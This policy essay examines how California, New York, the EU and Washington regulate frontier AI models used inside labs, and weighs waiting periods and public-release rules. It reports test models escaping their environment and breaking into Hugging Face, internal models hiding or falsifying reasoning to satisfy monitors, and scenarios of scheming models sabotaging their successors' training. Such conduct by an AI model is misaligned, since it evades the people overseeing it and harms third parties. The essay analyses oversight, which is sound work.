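In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public heard about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

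The law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds of incident require serious harm. These three are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control, and death or injury from the theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

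The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped its test environment without deceiving anyone at the lab would not qualify, even if it entered many other companies' computers. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

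The rule on stolen weights leaves an even bigger gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best internal model, SB 53 would not require the lab to tell the state until somebody was hurt as a result. By then the thieves might have had the model for months, and the lab might not be able to connect the injury to the theft. Data breach or securities laws could require disclosure in some cases, but they weren't written to ensure that a safety regulator learns a dangerous model has been stolen.

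OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, has since proposed extending it to models still in training or evaluation. Until lawmakers act on that proposal, the law's incident-reporting rule works best after a disaster, which officials would probably hear about even without the rule.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing most of its text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the redaction rule and the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and deployment. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act.

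The differences matter more for internal models than for public ones.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule for internal risk summaries | Three months, or one the lab chooses | Three months, or one the state agrees to |
| Sharing the summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe it happened |
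| Registration of large developers | None | Required before they develop or operate a frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under the registration rule, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, so the state will know which companies to watch even if they have released nothing. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't require a list of models. Unless the office asks for more, a lab could train three new internal models in the two years before its next renewal without reporting them in its statement.

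Under the RAISE Act, New York's office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could, for example, require labs to name each internal model above a certain level of ability. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power, and lawmakers had also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. For internal models, New York's rule-making power is probably the most useful part of the RAISE Act, if the state uses it.

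The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would cover an internal model used by a lab's staff in Manhattan. If the lab kept the model in California offices and data centres, it could argue that the act did not apply, at least until it had customers in New York.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it, like the California and New York laws, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

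### When does EU law cover an internal model?

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why those duties may cover an internal model, even though they begin when a company places a model on the EU market.

The act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software and tools that make it useful. A company can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use", which seems to include use by its own staff. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the act, a model should count as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Labs nearly always connect an internal model to tools and company data before staff use it for real work. Kwon and Casper, drawing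 on an earlier analysis by Matteo Pistillo, conclude that the act would cover most internal models in operational use this way.

That conclusion is probably too confident, because Recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. In the same week, an internal model like Mythos Preview could write code for a lab's commercial services, which looks essential to a product, and test research ideas, which doesn't, since most of them will never reach a customer.

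The act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a lab that uses AI to speed up its commercial work. They read the first as applying before any use of the model, internal or external, and the second as meant for systems such as models built to study safety. These readings are sensible, but Kwon and Casper describe the boundaries as untested.

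Where a company uses its model may matter more than any of this, because the "own use" argument concerns systems that a company uses in the EU. If Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview only in the United States between February and April 2026, the case for applying the act to that use was weak. It would have been much stronger if even one team had used the model in an EU office.

The rule is simpler for a model supplied to partners. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU as part of its business, even if the model is free or unavailable to the general public. Mythos Preview would have met that test as soon as a Glasswing partner used it in the EU, even if it was called a restricted preview.

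Once the act covers one of the most powerful models, its maker can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories assess risks throughout the model's life, including its development, and reassess them when the model gets much more computing power or new tools. Reassessing after such changes suits internal models better than a quarterly date does, because a lab can make a model much more capable by giving it access to training systems. But the lab decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety case.

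Regulators receive much less information about a model that a lab uses only internally. When a lab places a model on the market, it sends them a detailed Model Report with test results and a description of the model's abilities. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly get the lab's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. When signatories publish summaries of either document, they can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

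The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. Signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release it. The Hugging Face attack would fit these rules far more easily than SB 53's, if the models were within the act's scope.

### Voluntary reviews in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The order also provides for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. It creates no licensing system, and a lab that declines a review breaks no law, whether its model is public or internal.

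Classifying the benchmark makes sense because developers could train on leaked questions, and attackers could learn from them which skills worry the government. But agencies can't put secret questions to a model through an ordinary subscription, so they need the lab's cooperation to use their own benchmark.

The government has not published the framework for these reviews, and a public records request has revealed only part of it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge officials or labs against the full rules. If officials agreed not to look at a lab's internal models, or a lab withdrew halfway through a review, the public might never learn of it.

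The government can also apply pressure in other ways, as it did ten days later with the export-control order. The Commerce Department can reimpose those controls if Anthropic breaks its promises of 30 June, which makes the promises closer to an obligation than anything in the executive order. But Anthropic made them to get two products back to customers, and a lab with nothing on sale would have had less reason to make such promises.

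In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the government more power. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and even weights on request. The main penalty for not complying, however, is a ban on deploying the model. The bill defines deployment as letting a model leave the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't deter a company that doesn't plan to release its model.

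### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the Senate bill and the EU rules as they stood in January 2026, before Anthropic had announced any Mythos model. They found three recurring gaps.

The first gap is unclear scope. A model that helps to build its successor is doing research and useful work at once, so it is hard to tell when an experiment becomes regulated use. The word "extensively", which neither state law defines, matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. It appears only in the requirement to review risks before deciding to use a model widely. The duties to manage internal risk and send summaries to the state apply to "internal use" of any extent. The exemption for labs with low revenue and the narrow definition of catastrophic risk look like larger gaps.

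The second gap in the rules is that they assume a product stays the same between inspections. A lab might assess an internal model in January, then train it further on company data and connect it to new tools through February. Each change might look too small to report, but together they could make the model much more capable. The next quarterly summary would describe a version of the model that the lab had already changed. A lab might also make several variants of an internal model for different teams, and assess one while its staff used another.

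The third gap, in information, is the most serious because it makes the other two hard to detect. Regulators hear about an internal model only from the lab or from an employee willing to take a risk. Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem in the Senate bill, which would let the government demand almost anything from a developer, but the government would first have to know that the developer had something worth demanding.

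Each gap is hard to close. A rule could apply whenever a model does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive systems. This would match the danger well, but a regulator would have to trust the lab's description of the work. A limit on the computing a model uses would be easier to check, though it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Requiring the underlying test data instead of summaries would help with all three gaps, if the state had secure places to keep the data and staff who could understand it.

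### The laws applied to Anthropic's models

The duties in the state laws apply to each model, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so one transparency report can cover both. The report must describe generally applicable restrictions on use. But a lab must publish a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the lab's own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial. Anthropic could therefore argue that switching off a classifier for another thousand vetted customers requires no new report, even though it changes who can use the model's full capability.

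It is harder to determine when a report on Mythos Preview was due, because many partners were using it before the announcement. SB 53 doesn't count access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If those partners were mainly helping Anthropic test Mythos Preview, no report was due until they began using it mainly for other purposes. The report was due as soon as they started, while the model was still secret, if they were mainly finding flaws in their own software. The law doesn't specify how to treat a partner that was doing both.

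The table covers a lab large enough for the state duties to apply, and includes the RAISE Act as if it had already been in force.

| Law | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards | Mythos Preview from April: a stronger model for partners | Mythos Preview before partners had it: staff only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Public transparency report, which can cover both versions; confidential summaries of internal risk | Public transparency report once partners use it for real work; confidential summaries | No public report on the model; published framework applies; confidential summary, possibly after the internal period ends |
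| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, if the model operates in New York | As in California, if a partner or the lab uses it in New York | As in California, if staff use it in New York; the state knows the company but not necessarily the model |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed Model Report to the regulator once either version is supplied in the EU | Detailed Model Report once a partner uses it in the EU | Probably nothing if staff use it only in the US; disputed if they use it in the EU |
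| US executive order of 2 June | Voluntary review | Voluntary review | No duty to disclose that the model exists |

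## Which version should the rules control?

The main rules should apply to the strongest model a lab holds, starting before its staff use it for real work. The public version needs a separate check on its safeguards, because millions of strangers can use it. US state laws instead require the most public detail about a model when a lab releases it. People who want to change this disagree about how long a lab should wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and about whether the public should get the model first.

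### Five places to apply the rules

Governments usually test a product before it goes on sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. For AI, a rule on public release prevents misuse by people the lab knows nothing about. It also makes customers wait for models and sometimes lose access to them, as when Fable 5 was off the market for more than two weeks. If selling a model brings strict requirements and using it internally brings none, the rule gives a lab one more reason to keep its best model to itself.

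Rules on access to the restricted version prevent misuse by dishonest customers and by thieves who take over customers' accounts. The burden falls mostly on honest defenders, who have to work with a weaker tool while they wait for approval or if they are refused.

Security rules for the weights prevent theft. If the weights are stolen, the lab's other precautions hardly matter. The rules work equally well for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the two are the same file. But they don't stop a customer from misusing the model through a valid account, or the model from misbehaving on the lab's own computers. Good security also takes time. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to allow for more security.

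Rules on internal deployment can stop a lab from giving a model access to its code and training systems before anyone has tested how the model behaves. But they also slow the lab's research, which matters when rivals are a month or two behind, and require the lab to show officials some of its most valuable secrets.

These rules have to start early. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A rule that applied only once staff could use a model for ordinary work might have taken effect after the attack.

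The rules could instead cover the whole company, with one set of duties for all its models and inspectors who can examine any of them. A lab then couldn't escape a rule by renaming a model or making a slightly different copy. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November are a voluntary and limited example. This approach is expensive and intrusive, and it relies heavily on the inspectors' judgment because, as Cotra says, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a model.

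The table shows what a regulator would miss by using only one of these controls.

| Control | One model, two sets of safeguards | Stronger model for partners | Stronger model for staff only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | Vetted users; the lab's own use | Nearly everything about the stronger model | Everything |
| Access to the restricted version | Jailbreaks of the public version; the lab's own use | Theft; the lab's own use | Everything, since there are no outside users |
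| Security of the weights | Misuse through valid accounts; the model's own conduct | The same | Misuse by staff; the model's own conduct |
| Internal deployment | Jailbreaks of the public version; dishonest vetted users | Dishonest partners; stolen accounts | Theft or escape before staff use begins |
| Whole company | Individual jailbreaks and accounts that inspectors don't check | What partners do on their own systems | Whatever the lab hides from inspectors |

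If a regulator can choose only one, it should pick internal deployment and define it to include testing. Every model that a lab sells or shares is an internal model first. A February review of Mythos Preview, six weeks before the public announcement, would have given officials evidence of the model's full capability and conduct. But a review that early can't show whether the public version's classifiers work, because the lab may not have built them yet. The regulator would still have to review the public version before its release.

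### What should a lab do before its staff use a model?

The case for regulating internal use is older than the Mythos models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns of two outcomes. In one, a lab unknowingly uses a scheming model, one that secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, to do AI research, and the model gains access and resources unnoticed through that work. In the other, rapid progress inside one company gives it enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic government before anyone outside understands what has happened.

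Stix and colleagues make five recommendations. Before staff use a model, the lab should test it for scheming and check how well the lab can control it. Staff should get different levels of access according to need, perhaps with security clearances. The lab should set up a board to oversee decisions about internal use and a team to enforce them. It should write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. And it should plan for emergencies with the government.

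The system card for Mythos Preview would have been due by 24 February rather than in April. Stix and colleagues addressed their proposals to companies, though they say this doesn't reflect a view about who should eventually make the rules. They also suggest that the government help a lab with energy and security in return for information.

The tests would help much more with scheming than with concentrated power. A model that obeys its owner perfectly would pass every test for scheming, and would be even more useful to an owner who wanted power. The recommendation to inform the government matters most for the danger of concentrated power, and its value depends on whether officials would use the information well.

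The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has reached a similar position from outside the AI safety field. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Voluntary practice may have fallen short. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said labs had often not deployed internal safeguards.

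Anthropic's chief executive now wants a law covering much of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, sets out the essay's main provisions and comments on them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Under Amodei's proposal, a lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.

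The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. That would be a big change from current practice. Washington's framework for reviewing models is still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is so poor.

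### How much would a waiting period slow research?

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later make the period much longer. The lab could still test the model, use it for safety research or sell it. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next without human involvement.

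Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The promise covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so the company must judge the purpose of each project itself. For example, if staff use a new model to fix a fault in the training software, the fix could make the next model both safer and more capable.

A wait delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model lets a lab do research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the lab does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait delays the lab by 20 days. Each new model brings another wait, so the total delay can still exceed 60 days over several generations.

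Two groups have made more detailed estimates. Lifland gives figures for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent models.

| Rule, applied to each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
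| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait is about a sixth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day version and imagines six more generations of Claude before the most dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because work continues during them.

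Lifland is more positive about the waits but would make them longer, and prefers a cap on the computing power labs spend on AI research. A cap would apply to the company, so nobody would have to decide which model counted as new or what each project was for. But a capped lab could start using a dangerous model for research on the day it finished training.

These estimates measure only delay, but a waiting period would also give evaluators time to study a model before it shaped its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not into one of 60 or 14 days.

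### Should the public get the model first?

Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but would require the model to be in public use throughout, for at least 90 days, before the lab could use it to build a successor. The rule would cover the whole industry. Labs could take as long as they needed to build safeguards, and wouldn't have to release every model they trained. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to sell Fable 5 for 90 days before using Mythos 5 for its own AI research.

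Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for internal research and development, with no waiting period after release. Brinton thinks the rule would make progress visible and calm the race between labs without badly hurting their revenue or giving up the US lead over China, but admits that it would not slow AI enough on its own.

Anthropic's record in 2026 shows how much the proposals differ. The table gives the date when each proposal would have let the company use a model to build the next one. It assumes that Mythos Preview finished training on 24 February, when staff got an early version.

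| Rule | Mythos Preview | The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 10 March | 14 days after training |
| Amodei's wait | 25 April to 25 May | 60 to 90 days after training |
| Brinton's rule | Never, since the public never got it | 9 June |
| Patel's rule | Never, since the public never got it | 7 September |

If the days when Fable 5 was off the market didn't count, Patel's date would move to about 26 September. The Commerce Department's order would then have delayed Anthropic's research as well as its sales, even though officials were worried about a fault in the safeguards for customers. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on sale in September, so Patel's rule would have required the company to develop that model almost entirely with older ones.

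Patel expects four benefits. Labs would learn from wide use how to make their models behave better. The public and governments would see what AI can do in time to respond. No company could gain enormous power from a model that nobody else had. Labs would also have less reason to race. The benefits for public awareness and the balance of power are the most convincing, because Amodei's waiting period alone doesn't provide them. A lab could keep a model secret for 90 days and then use it to build the next one.

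The benefit for alignment is less certain, because Patel's proposal would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait. Three months of public use would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that research, which is what the lab wants it for next. Customers would still find faults in the model's work on long coding tasks, and some would probably turn up in research too.

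The rule would also need a good definition of public use. A lab could comply on paper by charging a huge price or allowing each customer three questions a day. It could also release a model and then train the internal copy further for research. A regulator would have to decide how much extra training makes that copy a new model and restarts the 90 days.

### Is a model that is unsafe for the public unsafe for the lab?

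Patel and Brinton both think that a model too dangerous to sell is too dangerous to use for AI research. Patel compares a lab that withholds such a model but uses it internally to someone who won't take a dangerous dog to the park, yet leaves it at home with a baby. On this view, an untrustworthy model is most dangerous in the data centre where a lab builds its next model. The next model will be able to do everything the present one can and more, so sabotage of its training could do more harm than misuse of the present model.

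The argument is strong when a lab withholds a model because it distrusts the model's own behavior. People familiar with the labs' work told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. A model that does this to customers will probably do it to researchers too, and they may have given it access to training data. The Hugging Face attack also happened without a malicious customer.

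A lab can contain a model used internally in ways that it can't with a model sold to customers. It can cut off internet access, limit the model to a few narrow jobs and have people check all its work. These measures make some internal uses safer than public sale. They help less with AI research, because a model needs some influence over its successor's code or data to do much to improve it, and even a contained model could leave a hidden fault there.

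The argument is much weaker when the lab is worried about malicious users. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. In the earlier invented example, the public version had 100 malicious users. At the same rate, a lab that gives the model to 5,000 employees should expect 0.05 malicious users among them. The lab also knows who its employees are, can read their requests and can dismiss them. So a model could be too dangerous to sell but reasonably safe for staff to use, as long as it behaved well and its weights were secure.

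Patel replies that a lab needs good monitors in both cases. If the monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of rogue AI agents corrupting the training data or leaving ways for the next model to escape. Patel concludes that the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

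The reply is partly right. A lab whose monitors miss obvious danger in public use should not expect them to find subtle sabotage. But the two jobs are hard for different reasons. Monitors of public use must handle a huge number of strangers, some of whom will keep trying until something gets through, and must work quickly without blocking too many honest customers. Internal monitors can be slow and expensive and raise many false alarms, because there are fewer users, and staff can review what is flagged. But the model itself may behave deceptively to evade them, may be more capable than they are, and may have information about how they work.

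A lab can therefore be good at defending against its customers and bad at defending against its own models. METR's researcher got past Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort, while the bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. The two tests were months apart and measured different things, but they suggest that Anthropic was better at defending against customers. This supports Patel's fear about what happens inside labs. It also means that a successful public release would be poor evidence that a model was safe to use for research.

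A regulator could keep the sound part of Patel's argument by asking a lab why it is withholding a model. If the lab does not trust the model's behavior, it should not use the model to build a successor until it has fixed the problem. If it fears only malicious users, it could use the model internally with close monitoring. Labs would be tempted to blame malicious users every time, so embedded evaluators would have to check the explanation against records of what the model has done.

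### Would a release rule spread dangerous abilities?

Under Patel's rule, a lab could always keep a model off the market by not using that model in research. But the leading labs highly value using their models in research, so the rule would pressure them to release. Managers would have a new reason to decide the safeguards were good enough, and the public would suffer much of the harm if the managers were wrong.

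A mistake might also be hard to reverse. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that later progress in safety may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities, because in a few years today's models will be easy to jailbreak and some of their capabilities will be just as deadly. This is most convincing for published weights, which nobody can recall. Anthropic can update Fable's classifiers or withdraw the model, as it did in June, but it can't take back anything people have already got from the model, including a weapon design or a large set of answers that a rival has used for training.

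The size of this risk depends on when someone else publishes weights with the same abilities. If that is months away, an early release by Anthropic adds a little danger, which the warning it gives defenders may outweigh. If it is years away, the release adds a lot of danger. The safeguards Patel insists on would reduce the risk in either case, but someone other than the lab should judge whether they are good enough.

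The rule would matter most for a model that nobody knew how to release safely. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think their labs already have such models. Patel's rule would keep those models out of AI research indefinitely, and labs would have to keep using older ones. That is much stricter than Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days. People who think a model's misconduct is the main danger will see this as the rule's greatest strength, while those who mainly fear hackers or Chinese competition will think it gives up too much.

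### What do the labs require now?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company tries to contain the model in a closed test environment. Once staff are using the model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

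日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives more detail on the research stage. Training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so if a model misbehaves for two days before anyone notices, the stop only limits what it does after that.

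OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further. It argues that a lab should have to document its safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries, because each new level of capability brings new and unexpected behaviour.

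Some of OpenAI's requirements depend on measured ability. *Path to Astra* says that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level requires stronger safeguards. A regulator could use a similar trigger and avoid arguing over whether a model was a preview, a product or an experiment.

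Anthropic's restrictions on internal use include its 24-hour review before staff get wide access to a model, and now the 14-day wait. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company also delayed a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland estimates that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic used the time to improve security, as its spokesperson told Mills, the delay may have done more to protect the weights than to slow the company down.

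Both companies now take precautions before release, the stage at which the law is weakest. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that EU law exempts what they keep in-house, but in the United States these precautions are mostly company policy. The company that builds the model also decides whether it is safe enough to use, and loses time if it decides the model isn't. Amodei's proposed law would let an outsider test that decision and let the government overrule it.

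### Would these rules protect the biggest labs?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He means that big companies are seeking rules that would serve their own interests. In September, he told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, and he opposes requiring them to get official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

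The suspicion is reasonable. Companies that ask for regulation often expect to cope with it better than their competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asking for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic can easily pay for risk assessments, licensed testers and desks for evaluators, but a start-up might not be able to. A government with the power to block models could also use it to favour one lab over another.

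Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's position that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with them should not protect a lab from liability. A company seeking protection would usually want one weak federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points and thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

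Liability is a particularly weak substitute when a lab uses its model only internally. Somebody has to suffer harm, trace it to the lab and sue. Hugging Face could trace its harm and sue because OpenAI admitted what had happened. If a rogue model quietly damaged the training of its successor, there might be no victim for years, and the eventual damage might be more than any company could pay for.

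Whether the waiting period favours big labs depends on how Congress defines "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared each new model with the best one in use anywhere, the leading companies would have to wait, and those behind them could catch up. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, a small lab two years behind would have to wait as long as Anthropic, and Sacks would have a much better case that the rule favours big labs.
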